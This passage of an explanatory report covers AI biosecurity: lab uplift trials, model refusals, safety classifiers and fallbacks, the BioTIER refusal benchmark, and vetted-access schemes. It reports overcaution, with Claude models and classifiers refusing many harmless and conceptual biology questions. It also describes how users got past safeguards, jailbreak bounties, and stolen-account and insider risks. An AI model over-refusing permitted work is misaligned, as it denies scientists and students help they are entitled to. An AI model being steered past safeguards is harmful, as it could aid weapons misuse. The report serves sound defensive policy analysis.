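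If the other 31 had picked the right pieces and then done as well as those who did, about 25 people would have completed this task instead of 12. That figure is probably too high, because people who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful workers. Even so, much of the apparent lack of manual skill could have been due to a lack of good advice.

The distinction matters because developers can correct bad advice much faster than novices can acquire manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. Their analysis tested the advice, and nobody has yet shown that new participants would do better with it. Still, anyone citing the trial as proof that a lack of tacit knowledge will hold novices back should take the new analysis into account.

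### Trained scientists

Trials with trained scientists have found larger effects, though only on written tasks. In 2025 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored nearly twice as high on a virology planning task when they had Claude Opus 4.5 as when they had only the internet. Anthropic ran two further trials for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. In one, scientists wrote a laboratory protocol. Those with the model got nearly two-thirds of the marks, while those with only the internet got about a third.

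A summary of the card, *Section 2*, reports that protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the work fail, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Since Opus 4.5 did better than the newer Opus 4.6, a difference of one failure may be mostly noise. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, which asked for a plan for a biological catastrophe, the graders found no plan that both received a great deal of help from the model and was likely to succeed.

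Anthropic's conclusions about its later models depend more on judgement. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace or greatly speed up the rare experts needed for a new kind of weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the lower threshold and judged that it had not reached the higher one, though it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already have ample resources.

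Anthropic reached the same conclusion about the higher threshold for Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review, agreed but found the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important evaluations, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside testers early access to the model for some other risks but disclosed no outside assessment for this one. The reviewers thought this level of testing would be too shallow for more powerful models.

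Nobody seems to have published a trial in which trained scientists do laboratory work with and without a model. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because trained scientists may get dangerous help before beginners do. *LLMs Didn’t Help Novices Build Viruses* argues that novice trials therefore measure the wrong group.

Expert trials are also harder to run. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices. Success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure, and the work needs closer supervision because it is more hazardous.

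### Which models could refuse

A trial of a model that refuses hazardous questions may underestimate what an unrestricted model could do. The studies differed in this respect:

| Trial | Safeguards on the models |
| --- | --- |
| RAND, 2024 | Public versions, whose refusals hampered participants |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Research version with fewer safeguards |
| Anthropic's planning trial, 2025 | Safeguards removed |
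| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1, with no mention of a special version |
| Hong and colleagues | Safety classifiers switched off |
| Zhang and colleagues | Safeguards in place |
| Anthropic's expert trial, 2026 | Probably a version without refusals, as in its other biology tests |

The Active Site study switched off the models' classifiers, so its result is fairly close to a test of unrestricted models. The models could still refuse, because they were also trained to, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory work that was unlikely to trigger refusals. Refusals therefore probably don't explain why so few people in the model group succeeded.

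In the computer study, novices improved greatly even though the models had their safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. The abstract says these participants "reported little difficulty", which is a stronger claim, since someone can have trouble and not mention it. Either way, the safeguards of mid-2025 did not stop most novices from getting useful answers to these questions, so removing them would probably have helped these participants only a little more. Removing safeguards would make a larger difference for a model such as Claude Fable, whose developer has since added much stricter screening for biology.

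### Forecasts and newer models

Before anyone knew the results of the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report that the median prediction was a success rate of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Even they greatly overestimated how much the models would help.

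The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After they learned the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They said the median would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. So they thought a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because an outbreak also depends on many other things.

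The forecasters expected slow progress. If the trial were repeated with new models, their median forecast for the model group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 11% is about eight people, and a trial that size could not reliably distinguish eight successes from five. If the forecasters are right, researchers repeating the trial would again find no significant difference. To detect one, they would need many more participants, or tasks that more of the control group can finish. The forecasts predate the finding that bad advice caused some of the failures. The 2026 figure may be too low, since newer models avoid several of the mistakes that held participants back.

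Models have improved greatly since the summer of 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview by itself scored 57% on the virology troubleshooting test, on which novices using models had averaged 28% and experts 22%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, AI agents (models that carry out many steps by themselves) now beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments. This design task is closely related to the step where many of Active Site's participants went wrong.

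The models do less well on the newest tests, which are closer to real laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the scientists had to choose their next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria drawn from what the laboratory decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. Unlike a novice, a trained scientist would often know which hint to give.

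OpenAI published a set of 100 routine laboratory problems in November 2026. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that older tests rely on charts and images selected for scientific papers, while real experiments produce failures and ambiguous images. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes other tests from the same month in which a model predicts the results of unpublished experiments or runs a simulated laboratory. These tests measure what a model can do alone, so they can't show how much it would help a person.

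As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with newer models. The original cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and developers released four leading models while it was running. The trial's co-author, writing for METR, proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. If a trial found more uplift than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model. The proposal does not work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall them.

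## How can a company that hosts a model block dangerous answers?

A company can train a hosted model to refuse, screen questions and answers with classifiers, pass doubtful questions to a weaker model, review stored conversations and close accounts. Anthropic uses all these measures for Claude Fable, its most capable public model, and has revised several of them since it released the first version in June 2026.

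### Refusals and classifiers

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they apply wherever it runs. They also draw on everything the model has learned about a subject, so a well-trained model can explain how a disease spreads and still decline to help someone spread it. But refusals come from the same training as the rest of the model's behaviour, and they can shift from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that, on tests covering many kinds of harm, the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat service improved the results.

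To correct a habit like this, a developer has to retrain the model and check that nothing else has got worse. A safeguard classifier is easier to change because it is separate from the model. Anthropic explains that Fable's biology classifiers look for both requests to do a restricted task and harmful content in the answer. Checking the answer is useful because even an innocent question can lead to a reply with hazardous details.

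Anthropic starts with a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution, about what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. It prepares training examples based on the rules, trains the classifier on them, and tests the result. The classifier can mistakenly let a dangerous question through (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Where dangerous and harmless questions look alike, reducing one kind of mistake tends to increase the other. Anthropic accepts more false positives by adding a safety margin, so that the classifier also flags some questions that are very likely harmless but close to dangerous ones.

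Classifiers also have to withstand deliberate attempts to get past them. Before the June release, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. In over 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a wide range of blocked requests. The UK government's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test, according to Anthropic. These tests concerned cybersecurity, and the launch announcement gave no similar figures for biology. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and costly that it can notice an attack before anyone uses it on a large scale.

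### Passing a question to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a question to Fable, a less capable Claude model answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. This is called a fallback. Someone whose harmless question sets off the classifier still gets a fairly good answer, so Anthropic can use a more sensitive classifier than it would tolerate if every flag ended in a refusal.

At the June launch, the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic applied stricter protections to Opus 4.8 because it could plausibly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) therefore gives too strong an explanation when it says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

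Opus 5, which now receives Fable's flagged biology questions, also knows the subject. It scored 55% on the current version of the virology troubleshooting test, compared with 59% for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on an older version of the test. Much of the protection against known hazards must therefore come from the weaker model's own safeguards, which include trained refusals and a narrower classifier that blocks a small set of questions about biological weapons. In SecureBio's tests, Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the questions it should have refused.

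The user mainly loses Fable's greater ability at advanced research. Anthropic said it restricted this kind of work as well because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapies. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, yet the strongest of them outperformed specialised protein models. The skill is valuable in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

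Finding a suitably weak model to answer flagged questions gets harder as a company's cheaper models improve. On a protein design test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%. Anthropic still sends flagged biology questions to the older Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8, perhaps because its newest Opus model would be nearly as useful to an attacker as Fable.

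The fallback is automatic in most Claude applications, but businesses that build their own software on Fable have to set it up. Without a fallback, one flag can ruin a long automated job. In a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on the tasks where its safeguards intervened, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

### How Fable's biology safeguards changed

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure averages all users and all restricted subjects, which also include cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. It is a poor guide to what biologists experienced, because most biology and chemistry questions to Fable led to a fallback. A biology student could have seen one in nearly every session, while someone who used Fable only to build websites might never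 have seen one.

Users soon posted examples of blocked questions online, including everyday ones about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* calls the filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic was acting consistently with its views. Anthropic had expected complaints. It could have waited for a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

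On 7 August, after suspending and then restoring access to the model, Anthropic introduced a narrower biology classifier. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the mix of questions stayed the same, most of the biology questions that triggered a fallback at launch were ones that Anthropic now considers safe for Fable to answer.

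In August, Anthropic gave the 85% as the fall in all biology-related fallbacks. In September, it wrote that the safeguards "fire 85% less often" for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim because it leaves out professional questions. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions. Neither announcement gives the share of dangerous questions that the old and new classifiers missed, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable became less safe.

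After the update, Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These subjects are difficult because legitimate research questions can resemble dangerous ones. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure crash, and many of the questions they had to answer would have looked like questions about a poison.

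Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, still diverts many biology questions, and scientists who need fuller access can apply for Mythos. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says the strong safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everybody.

Anthropic applies these restrictions even though it judges the model to be below its higher threshold, which is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It based this judgement partly on an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to plan difficult scientific work. Graders estimated that plans made with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5, but they scored none of the plans above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic's judgement but doubts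 that its methods would show when a model is about to cross the threshold. If he is right, it makes sense to restrict advanced biology early, because Anthropic might otherwise learn too late that the restrictions were needed.

### When almost every flag is a false alarm

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if dangerous questions are rare. In an example with invented numbers, people ask a model 10 million biology questions, of which 10 are malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious questions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 100,000 harmless questions and about 10 malicious ones.

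| | Malicious questions | Harmless questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | about 10 | about 100,000 |
| Let through | 0.1 on average | about 9.9 million |

Only about one flagged question in 10,000 is malicious. This is a base-rate problem, like the one doctors face when they screen healthy people for a rare disease.

The classifier already catches nearly all malicious questions, so catching more would hardly change the proportion of flags that are correct. Reducing false alarms helps more, but the reduction has to be enormous. An 85% cut, like the one Anthropic reported in August, would still leave 15,000 harmless questions flagged, or 1,500 for each malicious one. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in a million harmless questions.

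False alarms would fall unevenly on users, so a company that looks only at an average false-alarm rate of 1% could miss the harm to specialists. SecureBio found that most wrongly refused questions are close to a dangerous topic, and the people who ask such questions all day are specialists. If all 100,000 false alarms went to scientists who asked 50 questions each, 2,000 scientists would find the model useless for their work and almost nobody else would notice.

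Reviewing 100,000 flagged conversations at five minutes each would take more than 8,000 hours, or about a year's work for five people. The reviewers would read thousands of harmless conversations for each malicious one, and might well miss the malicious ones.

The response to a single flag therefore has to be automatic and do little harm when the flag is wrong. A fallback meets both conditions. If the company closed accounts instead, it would lock out about 10,000 innocent users for every attacker, assuming each flagged question came from a different person.

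A second check can make human review practical. If it also caught 99% of malicious questions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 1,000 harmless questions and 10 malicious ones would remain flagged. In practice the errors would overlap, because a vaccine researcher's question that sets off one classifier will probably set off a similar one. The second check is more useful if it uses different evidence, such as the rest of the conversation, the account's history, or the user's identity.

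### Keeping conversations and closing accounts

A user's questions over a few days can reveal a purpose that no single question does, but a company can see the pattern only if it keeps the conversations. When Anthropic released Fable, it began to require that data from all use of Fable and Mythos be stored for 30 days, including use through other companies' cloud services. It wanted to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false alarms so it could correct its classifiers.

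Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the change mainly affected businesses, because consumer subscriptions already included a retention period. Anthropic promised not to use the stored conversations for training or for anything unrelated to safety. It also promised to log every time a person looks at them and to delete them after 30 days in almost all cases. The 30-day limit protects customers' privacy, but a reviewer who becomes suspicious of a project that has run for six months may find only the last month of it.

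Some businesses cannot leave confidential material on another company's servers, even for 30 days. In September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the conversations in storage it controls, and automated monitoring checks them there. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. Until this system is available, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention. The classifiers can still block their questions as they arrive, but Anthropic has no stored conversations to review.

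Review by the customer should work well against a rogue employee, because the employer has a strong reason to stop them. It offers less protection if the organisation itself is hiding something. For example, the operator of the platform in the chikungunya case would have been a poor reviewer. The value of the new system will therefore depend on how carefully Anthropic selects the customers who can use it.

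Closing an account is the most severe measure, because it also ends all the user's legitimate work with the model. It therefore requires stronger evidence than a flag, and usually a person has read the conversations first. A ban works only while the company can recognise the banned user, and the operator of that platform returned within days. Anthropic also has a threat intelligence programme that investigates misuse, and procedures for responding quickly when somebody finds a way past the safeguards.

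### How BioTIER grades questions and models

Companies write their own rules about which biology questions are too dangerous to answer, and those rules differ. BioTIER, a set of 542 questions sorted into the three tiers that Marshall and colleagues defined, gives outsiders a common standard for comparing them. Of the questions, 249 concern knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, 149 concern dual-use research, and 144 are harmless.

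Each question also has other labels, including the organism or toxin involved, whether it is on official lists of dangerous agents, and how skilled the person asking appears to be. A company could use these labels to set finer rules, such as letting an institute ask general dual-use questions but not questions about listed agents. The questions also vary in tone, length and directness, so a model cannot do well just by reacting to alarming words. Ten of the 24 harmless themes are deliberately close to dangerous subjects.

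SecureBio asked every model each question ten times. A question blocked by the company's own filter counted as a refusal. Otherwise, three AI models voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what the user asked for. A reply that gave the information with a warning counted as an answer, and a general reply that left it out counted as a refusal. The graders did not judge whether the information was correct or practical, so the scores measure how much a company lets through but not how much the answers would help an attacker.

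SecureBio first tested the leading models of four companies in May 2026, and repeated the tests on 2 July:

| Model | Questions correctly refused, May | Questions correctly refused, July | Harmless questions answered, May |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |

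Three of the four models changed substantially within weeks. Google seems to have added a separate filter to Gemini, since all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself in May, but almost all came from outside it by July. Gemini also refused far more of the dangerous questions than before and still answered nearly all the harmless ones, so a company can sometimes strengthen its safeguards with little effect on ordinary users.

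OpenAI's model moved in the opposite direction, and the test cannot show whether the company intended this. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry and has automatic blocking for its mass-market models. Google rates Gemini 3.1 Pro below its threshold for CBRN risk but applies safeguards as a precaution. Yet by July Google's model was refusing more of the dangerous questions than OpenAI's, so a company's official risk rating is a poor guide to what its model will answer. These results are already out of date because they do not cover GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon.

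Anthropic's models are the most cautious and the most likely to refuse harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest refusal score of all 52 models, at 96.4%, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions. Anthropic's models are more likely than other companies' to refuse questions about concepts as well as requests for practical instructions. Refusing conceptual questions makes Claude less useful for teaching, and probably adds little safety when the concepts are in textbooks.

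Over 40% of the dangerous questions that the four best-scoring models wrongly answered concerned a single theme, which SecureBio does not identify for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that theme. Developers who test their models only against their own rules could easily miss such a gap, because a subject missing from the rules would probably be missing from the tests too.

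Only 10 of the 398 dangerous questions were consistently refused by all 52 models, and the most permissive model alone answered 379. One company's safeguards therefore do little to stop an attacker from getting a particular piece of information. They can stop the attacker from using the abilities of that company's model, which matters most when the model is much better than the alternatives.

### A nuclear classifier built with the US government

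SecureBio's specialists could write BioTIER from their knowledge of published science. An AI company cannot do the same for nuclear weapons, because governments keep much of the important information secret. Its staff may be unable to recognise a dangerous answer, and the people who could recognise one are not free to explain why.

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a nuclear classifier that it had developed with US national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The NNSA had been testing Claude models for nuclear risks. It gave Anthropic a list of indicators that help distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine. Anthropic could then build the classifier without learning the secrets behind the indicators.

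In preliminary tests, the classifier sorted conversations correctly 96% of the time, and Anthropic began using it on real conversations with Claude. That figure doesn't show how many false alarms the classifier produces in normal use, because a test contains many dangerous examples, while nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear physics is a student, an engineer or someone following the news.

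This arrangement would be harder to repeat for biology. The NNSA has both the secrets and the experts who know which details matter, so it can tell a company with some authority when an answer becomes dangerous. No agency has comparable authority in biology, where most of the hazardous knowledge is already in scientific journals and specialists disagree about which parts a model should withhold.

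## Who should be allowed to use the less restricted version?

Trusted access lets a company consider who is asking as well as what they ask. The company checks applicants and gives those it approves a version with fewer safeguards, usually for one field of work. Everybody else keeps the ordinary version, with its refusals and fallbacks.

The difference is large for some scientists. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to chosen targets in the body, the first step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked when outside laboratories tested them, whereas 10–15% is typical. But according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists who joined its plan for academic laboratories in August 2026 could use only the weaker Opus models.

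### From application to withdrawal

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* concerns computer security, but its public terms show in detail how trusted access can work. One administrator applies for the whole organisation. The administrator gives the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, describes what its security team does, and proves their own identity with a government photo ID and perhaps a live selfie.

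The programme has three tiers, and Anthropic asks for more evidence at each one. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that break into computer systems with the owner's permission. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation. A small firm without one can show that it has existed for a year, employs two certified testers and has done such work recently. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though heavy demand has slowed Red Team reviews.

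Applicants at every tier must also protect their accounts with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. The two higher tiers also require organisation-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Red Team Access covers at most 75 people and Specialized Access at most 25. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, everyone there loses access until the number comes down.

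Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to do security work for clients needs separate permission, and its clients may receive finished reports but may not query the model themselves. A similar rule in biology would have prohibited the platform in the chikungunya case, which let dozens of scientists use Claude through one operator.

After approving an applicant, Anthropic keeps records of conversations to look for misuse, although some customers are exempt. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

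OpenAI follows similar steps in biology. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show that they have authority to apply for their organisation and that the research fits its mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The organisation must confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, reviews who has access, and has named someone to watch for insider threats. It must also report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and agree to cover claims that others bring against OpenAI because of a violation.

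Both companies rely heavily on such confirmations. If one is false, the company has grounds to end the contract, and a wealthy institution has good reason to be careful because it may have to pay for any harm. But a signed statement that a laboratory reviews its staff's access is much weaker evidence than an inspector's visit, and an attacker who planned to kill people would not worry about breach of contract.

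### The schemes compared

OpenAI has several overlapping routes for life scientists. The *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, which apply through their account representative. Trusted Access for Biology Research covers OpenAI's general models, while organisations that need its strongest biology model apply for GPT-Rosalind instead. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a fourth route, in which OpenAI sponsors access for teams building defences against outbreaks. One of the first teams was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for made-to-order DNA.

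The terms in early December 2026 were as follows:

| Scheme | Who may apply | What it unlocks | What stays blocked or forbidden | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life Science Research Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Answers linked to making weapons or other acute risks | OpenAI |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations with a suitable research purpose | General models for biology research | Uses outside the approved research | OpenAI |
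| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations worldwide | OpenAI's strongest biology model | Malicious requests for help with biological weapons | OpenAI |
| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified teams worldwide that build defensive tools | Sponsored use of GPT-Rosalind | The same as for GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists | Mythos 5.2 for professional research and development | Safeguards outside the life sciences remain | Anthropic, which developed the programme with the US government |
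| Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic) | Organisations, and individuals for the lowest tier | Security work with Mythos 5.2 and some other models | Mass destruction of data, extortion and other attacks; biology safeguards remain | Anthropic, with the US government for the highest tier |

Anthropic keeps its two access programmes separate even though both give access to the same model. The biology safeguards still apply to a security tester who asks Mythos about engineering a virus. This separation limits the damage if Anthropic approves someone by mistake.

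None of these schemes offers a model that answers everything. Marshall and colleagues would also withhold the most dangerous of their three tiers, even from verified scientists. The only exception they consider is for biosecurity specialists, who would need deeper vetting and would use the access to test what a model can still do after its developer has added safeguards. This limit seems sensible, because a vaccine researcher needs detailed help with viruses but hardly anyone needs help evading the screening of DNA orders.

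### Proof of identity and evidence of intention

Companies can check an applicant's identity with a passport, use a business register to confirm that the employer exists, and use a work email address to link the two. These checks don't show what the applicant plans to do with the answers, so companies have to infer that from indirect evidence, such as whether the stated project fits the institution's mission.

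The scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases appeared to be real researchers, several with military or state connections. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that a single biology request can look legitimate even when it contributes to a dangerous project. A state programme could present an established institute, qualified staff and a plausible medical purpose, all of them genuine. Some of the staff might believe in the medical purpose, as most of Biopreparat's staff did.

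Checking identity is most useful against people who don't belong to an institution. Righetti estimates that science and engineering graduates account for most of the added risk from a strong AI coach, and many of them could not show that they work for a biology laboratory. The check also discourages attackers who could pass it, because the police can find them much more easily once they have given their real names.

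*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that verifying users would reduce both wrongful refusals and dangerous answers. A company that gives everyone the same answer to a question about altering a virus must either refuse honest scientists or help attackers. Verification would let it give laboratories the detailed answer while withholding it from the public. The company would still have to recognise which answers are sensitive, and a small classifier may not understand everything a much stronger model writes. Wybitul's proposed solution, which is theoretical, uses techniques from unlearning research to make the model itself indicate the category of its answer.

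*Know Your Scientist* (2026) uses the example of banks, where rules against money laundering combine layered identity checks with monitoring of what customers do later. A bank can't know a customer's intentions any more than an AI company can, but it can notice when a small bakery starts moving millions of dollars abroad. Similarly, an AI company could notice when a laboratory that applied to study crop diseases starts asking about human viruses.

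The comparison has limits. Payments move between named accounts, so an investigator can often follow them from one bank to the next. An answer leaves no trail once the user has read it, and the company can't freeze or recover it. Research also changes direction for good reasons, so a departure from the original plan is weaker evidence of wrongdoing than the bakery's payments. The company should probably ask about the project first, and suspend access only if the explanation makes no sense.

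### Stolen accounts and insiders

A thief who takes over a verified scientist's account can ask the model anything the scientist could. The stricter a company is with anonymous users, the more such accounts are worth stealing. Colleagues may also share a login because applying for another one is tedious.

Security conditions reduce this danger but do not remove it. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic allows Defense Access customers to use access keys, the codes software uses to log in, only if the keys expire within seven days. If a thief copies a seven-day key at a random moment, it will work for another three and a half days on average. That could be long enough for misuse, since Claude Opus 5 drafted the entire orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. After that date, Anthropic will stop accepting access keys for this tier and require forms of login that a fake website can't capture.

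Limiting the number of users reduces the number of accounts that thieves can take over. For illustration, suppose they take over one account in 1,000 each year. If 100 organisations had 75 approved users each, thieves would take over seven or eight accounts a year. With 25 users each, they would take over two or three. The risk grows with every account, which is a reason to approve only the few people in an institute who need access, rather than the whole institute.

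Insiders are harder to stop because they don't need to steal anything. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax letters, had a professional reason to study anthrax, and an identity check would have confirmed it. Background checks can reveal a criminal record, but a scientist who turns dangerous may not have one.

Supervision by colleagues is probably the best defence, so OpenAI's questions about misconduct channels and named overseers are more useful than they may look. A laboratory head knows what the group is supposed to be working on and can recognise an odd question that an outside reviewer would miss. OpenAI also limits customers by contract to the research in their approved application. A classifier could enforce part of that limit automatically, for example by allowing an influenza vaccine team to get detailed answers about influenza but not about smallpox. This would reduce what an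 insider or a thief could learn, although the team would have to apply again whenever its research topic changed.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

Every check on applicants also excludes some honest people. Suppose that 10,000 scientists apply for access and five of them want help with a weapon. The company approves 95% of the honest applicants and stops four of the five attackers. It turns away about 500 honest scientists, or 125 for each attacker it stops. The fifth attacker gets better access than an anonymous user could, so the company still has to monitor the people it approves.

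The 500 scientists would come disproportionately from large organisations. A large pharmaceutical company already has a security department and a lawyer to read the terms. A three-person start-up may have neither, and a retired virologist has no institution to apply on their behalf. OpenAI's biology schemes are for organisations, so independent researchers can't use them.

Anthropic's cyber programme offers a partial solution. If a small testing firm has no accreditation, Anthropic accepts recent work and certified staff as evidence, which a small firm can provide. A biology scheme could similarly accept a reference from a university's biosafety committee, or let an established institute vouch for a smaller partner and supervise its use.

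Scientists in poorer countries face obstacles that better paperwork may not remove. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives reasons for turning organisations down. Some concern the applicant, such as the nature of its work. Others concern where it operates, including the legal environment and the risks that someone will divert the capabilities or force the organisation to give them access, as when a government orders a laboratory to hand over its login. This fear is reasonable, but an honest laboratory cannot change its country's laws.

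Excluding such laboratories can also make everybody less safe. In May 2026, a strain of Ebola with no licensed vaccine was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccines, was using GPT-Rosalind in its work to develop vaccines faster, including for this outbreak. An intermediary like this can bring the benefits to countries where a company hesitates to approve laboratories directly. But the intermediary also decides which projects matter, and local scientists may notice a new problem before it does.

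OpenAI now accepts applications for GPT-Rosalind from eligible organisations worldwide. Anthropic began its life sciences programme with US organisations only, but said in September that it was working with the US government to admit more domestic and international partners. Being allowed to apply doesn't mean an organisation is likely to be approved, however. Neither company seems to publish approval rates by country or size of institution, which would show how open the schemes are in practice.

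Some people can benefit without getting direct access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that uses the model to scan a customer's software for weaknesses and suggest repairs. The product limits the model to this task, so the customer doesn't need to be able to ask it unrestricted questions. Some biological work, such as checking a laboratory's data for errors, could be handled the same way. Original research is poorly suited to this approach, because scientists often don't know in advance what they will need to ask.

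### Companies as licensing bodies

If one model is far better than the alternatives, the company that owns it can influence who does the most advanced research. OpenAI and Anthropic both reserve the right to end access at their sole discretion, and their published terms provide no appeal to an independent body. Some of their criteria involve political judgements. For instance, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

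Governments have partly left companies to decide who gets access. In May 2026 President Trump postponed an executive order that would have created a process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. A little over a week later OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to selected government agencies. Buntz observes that OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access after the US government had declined to standardise them.

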